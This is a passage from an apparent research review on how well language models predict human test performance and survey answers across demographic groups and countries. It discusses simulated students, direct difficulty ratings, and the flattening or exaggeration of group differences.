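Romero and colleagues could have run a harder test with data they already had. On ICAR, a model could be given the success rate of the later English-speaking sample and predict that of the Chinese secondary pupils, since the two groups share no members. On TIMSS, it could predict Egypt's result on each question from the American one. Comparing these predictions with two baselines, the unchanged starting rate and that rate shifted by a fixed amount, would show whether the model adds any information specific to the second population.

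One possible source of data on adults is PIAAC, the OECD's survey of adult skills. *Conditional Endorsement* (2026), a simulation study of Canadian AI policy, explains that the survey's second cycle tested literacy, numeracy and problem solving in people aged 16 to 65. It also recorded their education, employment and use of technology. A researcher could give a model the success rate of recent graduates in one country and ask it to estimate the rate for 60-year-olds in another country who left school early. The researcher would need to fix the prompt beforehand and choose questions whose results the model can't have memorised.

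PIAAC would still leave out children, people over 65 and every country that has never taken part. Those populations would require new data, but perhaps not much. A random sample of 100 adults measures a success rate to within about ten percentage points. If the models disagreed as widely about the adults of one poor country as they do about the world, giving a few dozen questions to a sample of that size would be enough to show that some models were badly wrong.

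### Newer models

All five models date from 2025, and much stronger ones have appeared since. No replication with the newer models seems to have been published. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, which had some of the underlying data, didn't repeat the extrapolation. *Tracking AI progress across 18 cognitive dimensions* says that a robust way of anchoring the scales to the world population still needs to be found.

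A stronger model might have better information about schooling in Indonesia or Morocco, and so do better on the countries where the 2025 models failed. Vivalt's results with GPT-6 Astra give some reason for optimism, since forecasting treatment effects also requires knowledge of how people behave. But the closest evidence on test questions suggests otherwise. *Can LLMs Really Understand Item Difficulty Levels?* (2026) compared several models' difficulty ratings with real results from a large reading and writing test. All of them struggled to identify the hard questions, and GPT 5.4, the most advanced, tended to rate questions as easier than they were for test-takers. The study did not give the models a focal group's success rate, however, and having one might have corrected some of this bias.

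## Can a capable model represent people who get the answer wrong?

A language model that solves the flour question nearly every time may have difficulty representing Ghanaian eighth-graders, 94% of whom got it wrong. To estimate their performance directly, the model only has to predict how many of them get a question wrong, but to role-play them it has to get the same questions wrong as often as they do.

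People also struggle to set aside what they know when they think about someone who knows less, which psychologists call the curse of knowledge. *Towards Valid Student Simulation with Large Language Models* (2026) argues that a model can't "unknow" a method it has learned, so an expert's habits still shape its reasoning when the prompt asks for a novice. A good simulated student has to avoid expert shortcuts without behaving randomly. According to *StudentSim* (2026), instructors have found simulated students too attentive, too sophisticated in their language and emotionally flat.

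### Rating difficulty from the outside

In *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, Li, Chen and colleagues asked 21 models to directly rate the difficulty of questions from four exams that real candidates had taken. The exams were the US medical licensing exam (667 questions), a Cambridge test of English reading (793), and the verbal and mathematics parts of the SAT, a US college admission test (1,338 and 1,385). The models saw each question with its correct answer.

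The rank correlation between the models' ratings and the real difficulties averaged 0.28. It was highest for SAT mathematics, at 0.41, and lowest for medicine, at 0.13. GPT-4.1 did best overall, at 0.44, while the newer and more capable GPT-5 reached 0.34. Llama 2 7B, one of the weakest models, scored 0.04. Greater capability seems to improve performance on this task up to a point, but not reliably beyond it.

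Most ratings were near the easy end of the scale, so the models overestimated the students. The models, particularly the stronger ones, also agreed with one another more than with the students. They evidently share mistakes, which is a problem if their estimates are then used to score AI systems.

A model's difficulty ratings barely reflected its own mistakes either. Li and colleagues calculated how often a model rated a question it had got wrong as harder than one it had got right. The average across models was 56%, compared with 50% by chance.

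Having the models also rate each question from the viewpoint of a weak, an average and a strong student helped a little. Averaging all the ratings raised the mean correlation from 0.28 to 0.35, and GPT-5's from 0.34 to 0.47. Any single viewpoint could make the ratings better or worse. The team thinks the gain came from averaging out noise, and that the models had not learned to think like students.

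Newer results on medical questions are better than the poor average from 2025. In *LLMs as Judges and Examinees for Medical Item Difficulty Prediction*, Claude Opus 5's direct ratings had a rank correlation of 0.44 with real difficulty on 201 questions from the same medical collection. GPT-5, the best of the earlier models, had reached 0.36 on the full set. On an exam for physician assistants, Claude Opus 5 reached 0.49. However, a correlation of 0.44 still leaves many questions ranked far from their real difficulty.

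The medical study also had smaller models compare questions in pairs and say which would be harder for the candidates. For the best of these models, Gemma 4 31B, this raised the correlation on the medical licensing exam from 0.35 to 0.42. A likely reason is that comparing two questions requires less information about the candidates than estimating a success rate does. You can often tell that one question is harder than another without knowing whether 80% or 40% of people will solve it.

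The study's most accurate system learned from the known difficulties of 466 questions before predicting those of the other 201. Even so, its absolute accuracy was only slightly better than that of giving every question the average difficulty, with a root mean squared error of 0.278 compared with 0.311.

### Playing a weaker student

Li and colleagues also hid the answers and had the models take the exams in character. Playing a weak student typically changed a model's score by less than one percentage point. GPT-5's score on the medical exam fell from 94.6% to 93.9%, and 12 of the 21 models scored higher on that exam as weak students than with no role. The prompts contained little description of weak students and no examples of real mistakes, so this tested the simplest kind of role-play.

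Balog and Bakken (2026), in *"Act Like a 5th Grader" is Not Enough*, ran a closely controlled version with children. They used 71,789 answers to questions about short texts, given by 2,359 Norwegian pupils in grades 4 to 6. They split the pupils by class into two halves and used one half (1,198 pupils, mean accuracy 68.7%) as the target. The other half scored 66.1%, which shows how much two groups of real pupils can differ by chance.

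Six models then took the test as fifth-graders, with a prompt that told them the student "may not always answer correctly". They scored between 95.6% and 98.5%. Two of the models repeated the test with instructions in Norwegian and scored no lower.

The simulated pupils' scores also varied too little, bunching near full marks while real pupils' scores ranged widely. Balog and Bakken measured the difference with the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are identical and 1 when they don't overlap. The two halves of real pupils differed by 0.006, while the models differed from real pupils by 0.63 to 0.77. Pure guessing, which gets only 38% right, came closer than any model, at 0.52, because guessers' scores differ from one another.

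The researchers limited the models' memory so that they would fail for a reason. Each model read the text, wrote down at most four facts from it, and then answered the questions using only those facts. The researchers chose the limit of four because psychologists estimate that adults can hold about four items in mind at once. They did not tune it to the pupils' results.

This shrank the gap in mean accuracy from 27–30 percentage points to 3–13, and the divergence to between 0.09 and 0.19. Keeping four facts at random from a list of twelve worked about as well as keeping the four that the model rated most important.

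But the simulated pupils still failed on different questions from the real ones. Success rates by question correlated at 0.90 between the two halves of the real pupils, but at only 0.22 to 0.38 between real pupils and the memory-limited models. Random guessing correlated with real pupils at 0.41, presumably because questions with several boxes to tick are hard for children and guessers alike. In another version, the model saw the question first and looked for two relevant facts. This raised the correlation to as much as 0.46 but left accuracy 23 to 28 points too high, so no version matched both the real pupils' overall accuracy and which questions they found hardest.

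This method is also limited to removing information from the prompt. Researchers can take away the text that a reading question depends on, but the flour question depends on knowing how to divide 6 by 1/5, which the model learned in training.

### Using mistakes that models really make

A researcher can treat a collection of different models as the class, without asking any model to act as a student. Weak models fail some questions that strong ones solve, so the share of models that answer a question correctly measures its difficulty.

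Li and colleagues did this with their 21 models. The resulting difficulties had rank correlations with the human ones of 0.13 for medicine, about 0.3 for the two verbal tests and 0.39 for SAT mathematics. The average correlation was 0.28, the same as for a typical model's ratings. Li and colleagues describe the method as worse than asking the models for ratings, but that is true only of the better models.

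The main obstacle is that the models fail too rarely. Among the third of medical questions that candidates found hardest, 70% were each solved by more than 90% of the models. If nearly every model solves two questions, researchers can't use the models' answers to tell which one people find harder.

The probabilities a model gives to the answer options contain more information than whether its answer is right. A model may choose the right option on two questions while giving it a probability of 99% on one and 55% on the other. In the medical study, the best correlation from right and wrong answers was 0.27 on both exams, while the best correlation from the probability of the correct option was 0.33 on one and 0.39 on the other. Adding such signals to the pairwise comparisons brought only small gains, which could be due to chance.

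### Simulated classrooms

The best results for role-play come from school mathematics. Acquaye and colleagues used 631 multiple-choice questions from the US national school assessment, which tests representative samples of pupils. Ten open-weight models, which anyone can download, each played 300 pupils per question. The team compared the share of simulated pupils who answered correctly with the share of real pupils who did.

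Correlations for single models ranged from 0.42 to 0.78. Combining the three best models, all from Google's Gemma family, gave correlations of 0.75 for grade 4, 0.76 for grade 8 and 0.82 for grade 12. When the same ten models directly estimated the percentage of pupils who would succeed, the correlations were close to zero.

Models that were worse at mathematics tended to simulate pupils better. Gemma 2 27B solved 74% of the questions on its own and had correlations of 0.68 to 0.78, while Llama 3.3 70B solved 92% and had correlations of 0.46 to 0.56. But the pattern isn't consistent. Llama 3 8B solved 81% and simulated pupils worst of all, and within the Gemma 3 family the largest and most accurate model simulated them better than the smallest. A model's family seems to matter at least as much as its mathematical ability.

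An older study, *Psychometric Alignment* (He-Yueya, Ma and colleagues, 2024), found a similar pattern. It introduced a measure of whether the same questions are hard for a group of language models and a group of people. The measure fits the one-parameter model to each group's answers and correlates the two sets of question difficulties. On 50 mathematics questions from the Eedi platform, the correlation between two groups of real pupils, mostly aged 11 or 12, was 0.93. Language models playing pupils of a given age, sex and family income reached 0.58 at best. The small Llama 8B was among the best, while GPT-4, tested with only one kind of prompt, reached 0.20. On a test of toddlers' vocabulary, however, the larger Llama 70B did best.

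The prompt that worked best on the mathematics questions had the model decide whether the pupil could solve the problem, and give a plausible wrong answer if not. This combines the two methods, because the model makes a direct judgement before it answers as the pupil.

There are reasons to be cautious about the high correlations in Acquaye and colleagues' classrooms. On 150 British questions from Eedi, Gemma 2 9B's correlation was only 0.31, compared with 0.61 to 0.74 on the US assessment. The US questions are also public, so the models may have seen them in training. The team replies that a model that had memorised the pupils' results should have been able to state them when asked directly. This is a good argument against simple recall of the percentages, but it doesn't explain why the method did so much worse on the British questions.

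The simulated pupils also often made different mistakes from real pupils. Their most common wrong answer matched that of real pupils on 31% to 47% of questions, depending on the model. Picking a wrong option at random would match on 33% of questions with four options and 25% of those with five.

Most importantly for extrapolation, the researchers chose the mix of ability in the simulated class. They made 25% of pupils "below basic", 35% "basic", 25% "proficient" and 15% "advanced", to resemble the usual pattern in American schools. This mix affects the simulated success rate just as the weights affect the estimate in post-stratification. If the four levels succeeded at rates of 20%, 45%, 75% and 95%, the American mix would give an overall rate of 54%, while a class with 70% of pupils below basic, 20% basic, 8% proficient and 2% advanced would give 31%. Someone simulating Ghanaian pupils or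 the world population would need to know the right mix already, but finding it is much of the purpose of the extrapolation.

The study also did not test a prediction about the difference between two groups. The simulated success rates correlated at about 0.7 with girls' success rates and also with boys'. Since girls and boys mostly find the same questions hard, estimates could correlate this well with both without containing any information about where the groups differ.

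### How a good ranking can come with the wrong level

These studies conflict less than they seem to, because they measure different things. Suppose a model playing a pupil drops the role on a share $\ell$ of occasions and simply solves the question. Otherwise it succeeds exactly as often as real pupils do. If $p$ is the true success rate, the simulated rate is

$$s = \ell + (1-\ell)\,p$$

With $\ell = 0.8$, true rates of 79%, 52%, 38% and 6% become simulated rates of 96%, 90%, 88% and 81%. The correlation between the two sets is 1, although the last estimate is 75 points too high.

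Acquaye and colleagues used correlations as their main measure because they wanted to rank questions before testing them on children. Balog and Bakken also wanted the level and spread of scores, which role-play got most wrong. Their models ranked questions poorly too, which is consistent with the formula if the models drop the role more often on some questions than on others.

| Study and method | Correlation with real difficulty | Level of success | Spread of scores |
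|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, direct ratings | 0.28 on average, 0.44 for the best model | Ratings too easy | Not applicable |
| Acquaye and colleagues, direct percentages | About 0 | Not reported | Not applicable |
| Acquaye and colleagues, role-play | 0.42 to 0.78 for single models | Depends on the chosen skill mix | Depends on the chosen skill mix |
| Balog and Bakken, role-play | 0.24 to 0.33 | 27 to 30 points too high | Far too narrow |
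| Balog and Bakken, memory of four facts | 0.22 to 0.38 | 3 to 13 points off | Much closer |

A realistic spread of scores doesn't guarantee a realistic ranking of questions by difficulty, either. He-Yueya and colleagues shuffled each real pupil's right and wrong answers among the Eedi questions. Every pupil kept the same total score, so the distribution of scores matched the real one exactly. But the question difficulties calculated from the shuffled answers had a correlation of only 0.07 with the real difficulties.

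The conflicting results on direct estimates are harder to explain. GPT-4o's difficulty ratings for SAT mathematics had a rank correlation of 0.55 with the real difficulties, but its percentage estimates for the US school assessment had correlations of 0.15 or less. The SAT prompt included the correct answer and asked for a difficulty rating, whereas the other prompt contained only the question and asked for a percentage. Either difference might explain the conflict, as might differences between the exams. The failure of one prompt is weak evidence against direct estimates in general.

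Acquaye and colleagues may have had more success with role-play than Li and colleagues because their prompts described what pupils at each level can and can't do, and because many of their models made real mistakes in mathematics. If so, as models get better at the questions, acting out wrong answers will probably get harder for them, even though greater knowledge of schools and exams should help them estimate how many people fail.

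### Simulated ages and secret facts

Recent models still have trouble imitating a person of a given age. *Evaluating Cognitive Age Alignment in Interactive AI Agents* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested models on ten browser tasks modelled on a standard intelligence test for children, telling each model to be 7, 10, 13 or 16 years old. GPT-5.4 scored 53%, 49%, 46% and 52% of the available points at those ages, so it did slightly better as a 7-year-old than as a 16-year-old.

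The simulated seven-year-old's abilities were also oddly uneven. On a scale where the average child of each age scores 100, it scored 180 for working memory and 70 for visual reasoning. Its failures on the visual tasks probably reflect GPT-5.4's own weaknesses and have little to do with the age it was simulating. A simulated group could therefore have a plausible average score even if its members succeed and fail for different reasons than real people do.

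Shen and colleagues then derived explicit limits on vocabulary, memory and reasoning from recordings and writing by real children. With these limits, GPT-5.4's score now correctly rose with age, from 41% for ages 6–8 to 50% for ages 15–17. But nine points is a narrow range for ten years of development, and the youngest group still had a working-memory score of 180. Two smaller open-weight models showed no clear progression even with the limits.

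Newer models are much better at playing a character without revealing facts the character can't know. *The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models* (Zhang, 2026) uses scenes in which the prompt contains such a fact. In one, a character who doesn't understand Spanish overhears two mechanics say in Spanish that a mirror is hidden in a warehouse, and a companion asks what they said. Each scene has a second version with a different object and place, so lucky guesses can be subtracted.

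After this correction, eleven open-weight models used information from speech in a language their character didn't understand in 67% of cases, and from speech the character couldn't hear in 72%. Yet when asked separately, most of them correctly said what the character had heard and understood, which again favours direct questions over role-play. Five of six proprietary models rarely revealed the secret, and GPT-6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.7 did so in at most 1% of cases.

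In some models, this success depended on the prompt's layout and wording. Changing them raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate from zero to 21% and Claude Sonnet 5.5's from almost zero to 13%. Removing the secret from the prompt solved the problem completely, much as Balog and Bakken improved their simulations by removing the text.

Keeping quiet about a warehouse is also easier than simulating a pupil who struggles with fractions, because the character only has to leave something out. The simulated pupil has to make believable mistakes about as often as real pupils do. *Too Smart for Its Own Good?* (2026) collects 130 conversations in which simulated primary-school pupils went beyond what they were supposed to know, in tasks such as subtraction with borrowing. Two of its three tasks used GPT-5.3, so the problem continued after the models of 2024. The researchers chose these conversations because they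 contained such a lapse, so the collection can't be used to estimate how common lapses are.

### What one observed rate can fix

Demographic extrapolation as Romero and colleagues practise it largely avoids this problem, because their models don't have to produce wrong answers. The prompt about Bernard's walking speed, for example, gives the students' success rate as 19%, so a model has no reason to assume that the question is easy. Because the prompts include a measured rate for every question, they also provide a good ranking of the questions before the model adds anything.

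The curse of knowledge can still affect the adjustment from one group to the other. A model that overestimates students when it has no data may well overestimate untested adults too. Researchers could test how much of this error the measured rate removes by running the same prompts with and without it on groups whose results are known.

Models also don't always use a number they are given. Balog and Bakken told two models to play a reader who gets 65–70% of questions right and makes mistakes on the harder ones. The instruction had almost no effect on Llama 3.3 70B, which stayed 28 points away from the real pupils' mean. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite came within about seven points, and its correlation with the real difficulties rose from 0.29 to 0.34. This was role-play with one average for the whole test, so a direct estimate with a separate rate for each question should be easier. But in the TIMSS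 results, the models had each country's own rate in the prompt and still often ranked the questions badly.

An average score for a whole test is much less useful than a success rate for each question. Balog and Bakken took the models' nearly perfect answers and changed correct ones to wrong at random until the average score matched the pupils'. The resulting question difficulties still had a rank correlation below 0.1 with the real ones.

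For role-play, an observed rate offers a way to correct the level. If a simulation of the focal group succeeds at rate $s_F$ and the real group at rate $p_F$, the formula above gives the share of occasions on which the model drops the role, and this share can then correct the simulated rate $s_R$ of the reference group:

$$\ell = \frac{s_F - p_F}{1 - p_F}, \qquad \hat{p}_R = \frac{s_R - \ell}{1-\ell}$$

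Suppose simulated American pupils solve the flour question 90.4% of the time. The real rate is 52%, so $\ell$ is 0.8. If simulated Ghanaian pupils solve it 81.2% of the time, the corrected estimate for Ghana is 6%, which matches the real rate exactly.

However, the correction multiplies every error by $1/(1-\ell)$, which is five here. With 100 simulated Ghanaian pupils, the random error of about four points grows to about 20. Simulating more pupils would reduce that error, but not the error from the model dropping the role slightly more often for one country than for the other. If the share is actually 0.82 for the Ghanaian pupils instead of 0.80, the estimate becomes 15%. If it is 0.78, the estimate is below zero. The better a model is at the questions, the larger $\ell$ is likely to be, and the less reliable a correction based on a single observed rate becomes.

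Giving a model observed mistakes may help more than giving it an observed rate. *Simulating Students' Java Programming Errors with Large Language Models* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which GPT-4 produced an implausible mixture of programming bugs on its own, but realistic bugs when given descriptions of common student errors and their frequencies. A researcher could do the same for the flour question with a list of Ghanaian pupils' wrong answers, but someone would have to test the pupils first.

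## Do models reproduce differences between groups?

Extrapolation depends on the gap between groups, so a model can be useless for it even if its population average is right. Suppose half of a population are graduates, and 70% of graduates and 30% of non-graduates can solve an item. A model that estimates 50% for both groups has the right average, but a researcher who knows the graduates' 70% and applies the model's gap of zero will estimate 70% for non-graduates, which is 40 points too high. A model that estimates 80% for graduates and 40% for non-graduates has an average that is 10 points too high, but its gap is right, so the researcher will correctly estimate 30% for non-graduates.

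Most of the evidence about differences between groups comes from opinion surveys, so it applies only partly to tests. But these surveys often use the same questions in many countries and record respondents' backgrounds in detail.

### Nearly the same answer for everyone

Critics of simulated respondents have often looked for social bias, where a model represents some groups better than others. Boelaert, Coavoux and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bias. How Do Generative Language Models Answer Opinion Polls?*, found a different problem. They sorted about 27,000 World Values Survey respondents from Australia, Germany, Mexico, Russia and the United States into 687 cells by country, survey year, sex, age, education, employment and marital status. Several models then answered four questions as members of each cell: how happy they were, where they stood politically between left and right, how often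 they attended religious services, and whether most people can be trusted.

The team compared answers using the earth mover's distance, which measures how many answers would have to change, and by how much, to turn one distribution into another. On a question with two options, it is the difference between the percentages choosing the same option, so 60% and 50% are 0.10 apart. On a longer scale, an answer that has to move further counts for more.

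The simulated groups were too similar to each other. For Mixtral, an open-weight model, the median distance between two groups on the happiness question was 0.033, compared with 0.115 for real people. The error for a group depended mostly on how far its real answers were from the model's average answer, so the simulation was accurate mainly for groups close to that average.

The bias also changed from one question to the next without any pattern, so a researcher can't measure it on one question and remove it from the others. That correction would work if the bias were consistent, for example if a model always leaned towards the views of educated people.

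### The right amount of variation in the wrong places

In *Population Fidelity* (2026), da Silva, Lukk and colleagues reproduced this study, added newer models and split the problem into three measures. With $s_i$ for the real answers of group $i$, $m_i$ for the simulated ones and $d$ for the distance between two distributions, the first two are

$$\text{accuracy} = 1 - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i} d(s_i, m_i), \qquad A = \frac{\text{median}_{i<j}\; d(m_i, m_j)}{\text{median}_{i<j}\; d(s_i, s_j)}$$

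Accuracy measures how close each simulated group is to its real counterpart. The ratio $A$ compares the variation between simulated groups with the variation between real ones. It is below 1 if the model flattens the differences and above 1 if it exaggerates them. Structure is the rank correlation between the real distances $d(s_i, s_j)$ and the simulated distances $d(m_i, m_j)$ over all pairs of groups. It is high when groups that are far apart in reality are also far apart in the simulation.

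An example with three groups, who average 4, 5 and 6 on a 0–10 scale, shows why accuracy isn't enough. The three invented models below all reproduce the population's overall distribution exactly.

| | Group A | Group B | Group C | Accuracy | Variation ($A$) | Structure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real averages | 4 | 5 | 6 | | | |
| Same answers for all groups | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0.93 | 0 | 0 |
| Exaggerated differences | 3.3 | 5 | 6.7 | 0.93 | 1.67 | 1 |
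| B and C swapped | 4 | 6 | 5 | 0.93 | 1 | 0 (−0.5 before rounding up) |

The overall score is the geometric mean of the three measures, using $1/A$ instead of $A$ when $A$ exceeds 1. The exaggerating model scores 0.82 and the other two score 0.

This score has a weakness for extrapolation, because structure compares only the sizes of differences, not their direction. A model that swapped A and C, giving averages of 6, 5 and 4, would score 1 for both variation and structure, 0.87 for accuracy and 0.95 overall. But anyone using it to extrapolate from A to C would adjust the estimate in the wrong direction.

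Real models fell well short even on this lenient test. Across 164 combinations of model version, question and method of obtaining answers, median accuracy was 0.83 but median structure was only 0.06, so the simulations contained almost no information about which groups resemble one another.

The accuracy figure is also less impressive when compared with a baseline that ignores demographics and gives every group the survey's average answer. This baseline had an accuracy of 0.85 to 0.92, depending on the question, and only seven of the 164 combinations beat it, by at most 0.036. The baseline has an advantage because it uses real answers from the survey, but the comparison is reasonable because demographic extrapolation also starts from a real result.

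Noise in the survey probably explains part of the low structure. Some cells contain only about 20 people, and a percentage from 20 people has a typical error of up to 11 points, so real cells can differ by chance. But much higher scores are possible. GPT-5.6 Terra, the only recent proprietary model in the study, scored 0.73 overall on religious attendance, which requires a structure of at least 0.45. Its overall scores on the other three questions were between 0.27 and 0.42.

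Terra also had better structure than an old GPT-3 model in 109 of 120 comparisons within demographic groups, but a better score for the amount of variation in only 25. All the other new models were small enough to run on a single graphics card, so the median of 0.06 is good evidence against using small models but weaker evidence about the best ones.

### Teaching a model about a country or its groups

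Fine-tuning a model on a country's survey answers can bring its average answer closer to that country's without improving how well it reproduces differences between groups. The same team trained six models on typical German or Mexican answers to other questions from the World Values Survey. Mexican training raised the agreement between the models' average answer and the real Mexican average by 0.038 on a scale from 0 to 1, but it lowered the overall score for differences within Mexico by 0.010. With sampled answers, German training moved the average further from Germany's and didn't improve the group differences.

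Structure barely changed in either country. This isn't surprising, since the training data gave one typical answer for each country and so contained nothing about how groups within it differ.

Training on the answers of separate groups has given better results. In *Can Persona-Prompted LLMs Emulate Subgroup Values?*, Tan, Liu and colleagues (2026) used the answers of 2,012 people in Singapore to 214 questions. They trained small models on the most common answer in each of 50 groups, such as women, Buddhists or Malay men. They then tested the models on 48 unfamiliar combinations, such as young Muslims, and accuracy rose by an average of 17.4%. Without such training, GPT-4.1 predicted a group's most common answer 57.4% of the time.

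This is encouraging for extrapolation to a group that a survey has missed, provided the survey covers similar groups. But the models were tested on the same 214 questions they were trained on, and on 49 of those questions every group had the same most common answer. Some of the improvement may therefore come from learning what Singaporeans usually say. The original models did better for young, male, Chinese and Christian personas, and fine-tuning widened the disparities in performance between groups on measures that account for how far off an answer is.

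### A lookup table as the competitor

*When Synthetic Users Fail* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) compares simulated respondents with a demographic lookup table. For each demographic profile, the table gives the most common answer among real people who match it. If a profile is too rare, the table uses a broader group or, if necessary, the whole sample. The researchers built the table from half of the real respondents and tested it on people from the other half.

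Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and two Llama models answered ten questions from the US General Social Survey and 16 from the World Values Survey in 63 countries, each taking the role of about 100 real people for each question. On the American questions, the lookup table matched 58.9% of people's answers. The models matched between 49.6% and 58.9%, so the best only tied with the table. On the cross-country questions, the table matched 38.8%, while the models matched 17% to 25% when they gave a single answer and at most 28% when they gave a probability for each option.

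The models reproduced the answers of the population as a whole much better. When they gave probabilities, their overall distributions for the American questions were very close to the real ones, with a Jensen-Shannon divergence of 0.011 to 0.023. A researcher who checked only these overall distributions would have concluded that the simulation worked.

The models got the differences between groups badly wrong, usually by making them too large. Political views explain about 1.5% of the variation in Americans' confidence in banks, but up to 67% in the simulations. For attitudes to gender roles, the figures are about 10% for real people and 60–69% for the models.

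Chen and colleagues then tested how this would affect a decision, such as which demographic segment a campaign should target as the most likely to hold a certain view. The gap between the highest and lowest segments in Sonnet's answers was typically 2.3 times the real gap in the US data and 2.5 times the real gap in the cross-country data. For most models, the gap was typically two to four times the real one. Sonnet picked the wrong segment in 50% of the US cases and 72% of the cross-country cases. In 28% of the cross-country cases, it also produced a gap of at least 25 points where the real segments differed by ten points or less.

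Some of this inflation may be sampling noise. The real gaps are based on tens of thousands of people, while the simulated gaps are based on about 100 per question. If 100 people are spread evenly over seven political categories and each has a 20% chance of giving a certain answer, the highest and lowest categories typically differ by nearly 30 percentage points by chance alone. Picking the wrong segment also matters little when the real segments hardly differ.

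But noise can't explain the most extreme results. Real education groups differ by less than five points on whether the government or individuals should be responsible for providing for people. In Sonnet's answers, they differ by 74 points (95% interval 60 to 86). Using that gap to extrapolate from graduates to people with little schooling would give badly wrong results.

### Why some studies find flattening and others exaggeration

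Chen and colleagues describe the simulated population as a caricature, whereas Boelaert and colleagues found too little difference between groups. In *AI as Respondent*, Peng, Aassve and Cavalli (2026) gave five models descriptions of families that more than 11,000 people in China and the United States had rated. The models got the direction and ranking of the main effects broadly right, giving higher ratings to families with better communication, more respect in the community and higher incomes. But, as in Boelaert and colleagues' study, they understated the differences between groups of respondents, and they missed how men's and women's ratings differed.

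These findings can be consistent, because a model that always gives the most likely answer for the person it is simulating can exaggerate some differences between groups and erase others. If 55% of one group and 45% of another agree with a statement, everyone in the first simulated group will agree and everyone in the second will disagree, so a gap of 10 points becomes 100. If the real figures are 70% and 55%, everyone in both simulated groups will agree, and the 15-point gap disappears.

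*The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (Lam, Voo and Ma, 2026), a study of Singapore, contains clear examples of the second case. In it, GPT-5.4 played the same 2,012 people that Tan and colleagues used, with 14 personal details for each. The model's averages were moderately accurate overall, missing by about 0.4 standard deviations. But nearly every simulated person agreed that immigration fills important jobs, while real Singaporeans averaged 1.24 on a scale from 0 (disagree) to 2 (agree). On seven of 19 ethical questions, including one about benefit fraud, nearly every simulated person chose "never justifiable". Groups cannot differ on a question when all the simulated people give the same answer.

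Asking for probabilities should avoid this problem, but it doesn't reliably prevent exaggeration. In Chen and colleagues' cross-country data, demographics explained more of the variation in the larger Llama model's answers than in people's, and asking for probabilities cut the difference in share from 0.136 to 0.054. Sonnet's difference hardly changed there, and on the American questions it rose from 0.081 to 0.104. The model must also be overestimating how closely opinions follow demographics.

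The result also depends on the question. For models without cultural fine-tuning, da Silva and colleagues found flattening in all 26 combinations involving happiness or political position. For religious attendance and trust, they found flattening in 17 combinations and exaggeration in nine. Only one of those nine had a structure above 0.1, so the models mostly assigned the extra variation to the wrong groups.

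Prompts also differ in which personal details they include. Chen and colleagues' American profiles listed political views and party, while Boelaert and colleagues' profiles had neither. In *Inference, Memory, or Stereotypes?*, Shor, Kennedy and Austin (2026) tested 18 models on American policy questions and found that they relied heavily on partisan stereotypes and used other details much less accurately. Changing only the order of the details could shift the estimated support for a policy by ten points or more. Including politics in the profiles can't be the whole explanation, however, because Chen and colleagues also found exaggeration in the cross-country data, where the profiles didn't mention politics.

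Finally, the studies use different measures. The share of variation that groups explain, known as eta squared, is

$$\eta^2 = \frac{\text{variance between groups}}{\text{variance between groups} + \text{variance within groups}}$$

If two equally large groups have averages of 4.5 and 5.5, the variance between them is 0.25. With a variance of 4 within each group, group membership explains about 6% of the total variance, a share called eta squared. If a model reproduces both averages exactly but has a variance of only 0.25 within each group, eta squared rises to 50%, although the gap between the averages hasn't changed.

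Simulated people in the same group tend to agree too much, so a high eta squared doesn't prove that a model exaggerates the gap between groups. Chen and colleagues' separate measurements of the gaps are noisy but more relevant to extrapolation.

### Differences between countries

Extrapolating to the world population mostly means extrapolating between countries, and the broadest test of this covers 64 countries. In *Simulating human well-being with large language models*, Pataranutaporn, Powdthavee and colleagues (2025) gave four models detailed profiles of 64,000 people, 1,000 from each country. The profiles included income, health, education, religion and trust in government. The models had to predict each person's life satisfaction on a scale from 0 to 10.

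The models' predictions of satisfaction were off by 1.57 to 1.80 points on average. An ordinary regression was off by 1.37, though it had the advantage of being fitted to other people's answers in the same survey. The models did reproduce many broad patterns, such as lower satisfaction among people who were unemployed or in poor health.

The models' estimates differed much too little between countries. After adjustment for personal circumstances, actual satisfaction ranged from 2.1 points below the United States to 1.0 point above it, while the models' estimates mostly stayed within half a point of the United States. People in Mexico, Colombia and Peru are more satisfied than their circumstances would suggest, but the models put these countries level with the United States or below it. They also greatly understated how low satisfaction was in Ethiopia, Iraq and Zimbabwe.

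The same models understated how much satisfaction rises with income and overstated how much it rises with education. The researchers attribute this to how people write about these subjects. Much public writing presents education as a mark of success, but in the survey, education had little connection with satisfaction after accounting for income, health and marriage.

Income also matters more in less developed countries, but the models predicted nearly the same effect everywhere. This kind of error is hard to correct because adjusting for country and income separately doesn't remove it.

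The models' errors were larger in countries with lower incomes, less development and less internet access. Researchers most need model predictions for these countries, because school tests and online samples cover them worst.

When the researchers told Claude 3.5 Haiku that average life satisfaction is usually lower in sub-Saharan Africa than in most other regions, its errors for Ethiopia, Kenya, Nigeria and Zimbabwe shrank substantially but didn't disappear. Its predictions for countries that the prompt didn't mention also changed. The fact in this prompt described the people whose answers the model had to predict, whereas the measured result in Romero and colleagues' prompts describes the people who have been tested.

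### Which groups lose the most accuracy

Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *SimBench*, combined 20 datasets to test 45 models on predicting how a group's answers are distributed. Their score compares the model's error with that of a guess that all options are equally popular:

$$S = 100 - 100\,\frac{\sum_x |p_x - q_x|}{\sum_x |p_x - 1/k|}$$

Here $p_x$ is the real share of people choosing option $x$, $q_x$ is the share the model predicts, and $k$ is the number of options. The equal-shares guess gives each option a share of $1/k$. A perfect prediction scores 100, and one as accurate as the equal-shares guess scores 0. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.8, so its errors were on average about 59% as large as those of the equal-shares guess.

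Hu and colleagues then used five opinion surveys to measure how the score changed when they asked about a specific group instead of the whole population. Among the leading models, it fell by an average of 9.9 points for groups defined by how religious they are, 5.0 for political groups, 2.6 for education, 1.5 for age and 1.2 for gender. The losses would probably be smaller on typical questions, because the researchers chose questions on which groups differ a lot.

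A small loss doesn't show that a model has estimated the gap between two groups correctly, because where the groups answer almost alike, a model can ignore the group entirely and still have almost no loss. The small losses for education and age look promising, since both matter more than religion for most test results, but they have the same limitation.

Shor and colleagues found that models were substantially less accurate for groups defined by less common combinations of traits, such as Black Republicans. Surveys include few members of such groups, so researchers may be tempted to simulate them. But a model that relies on what is typical of Republicans or of Black Americans has little basis for predicting a Black Republican's answers when the two conflict.

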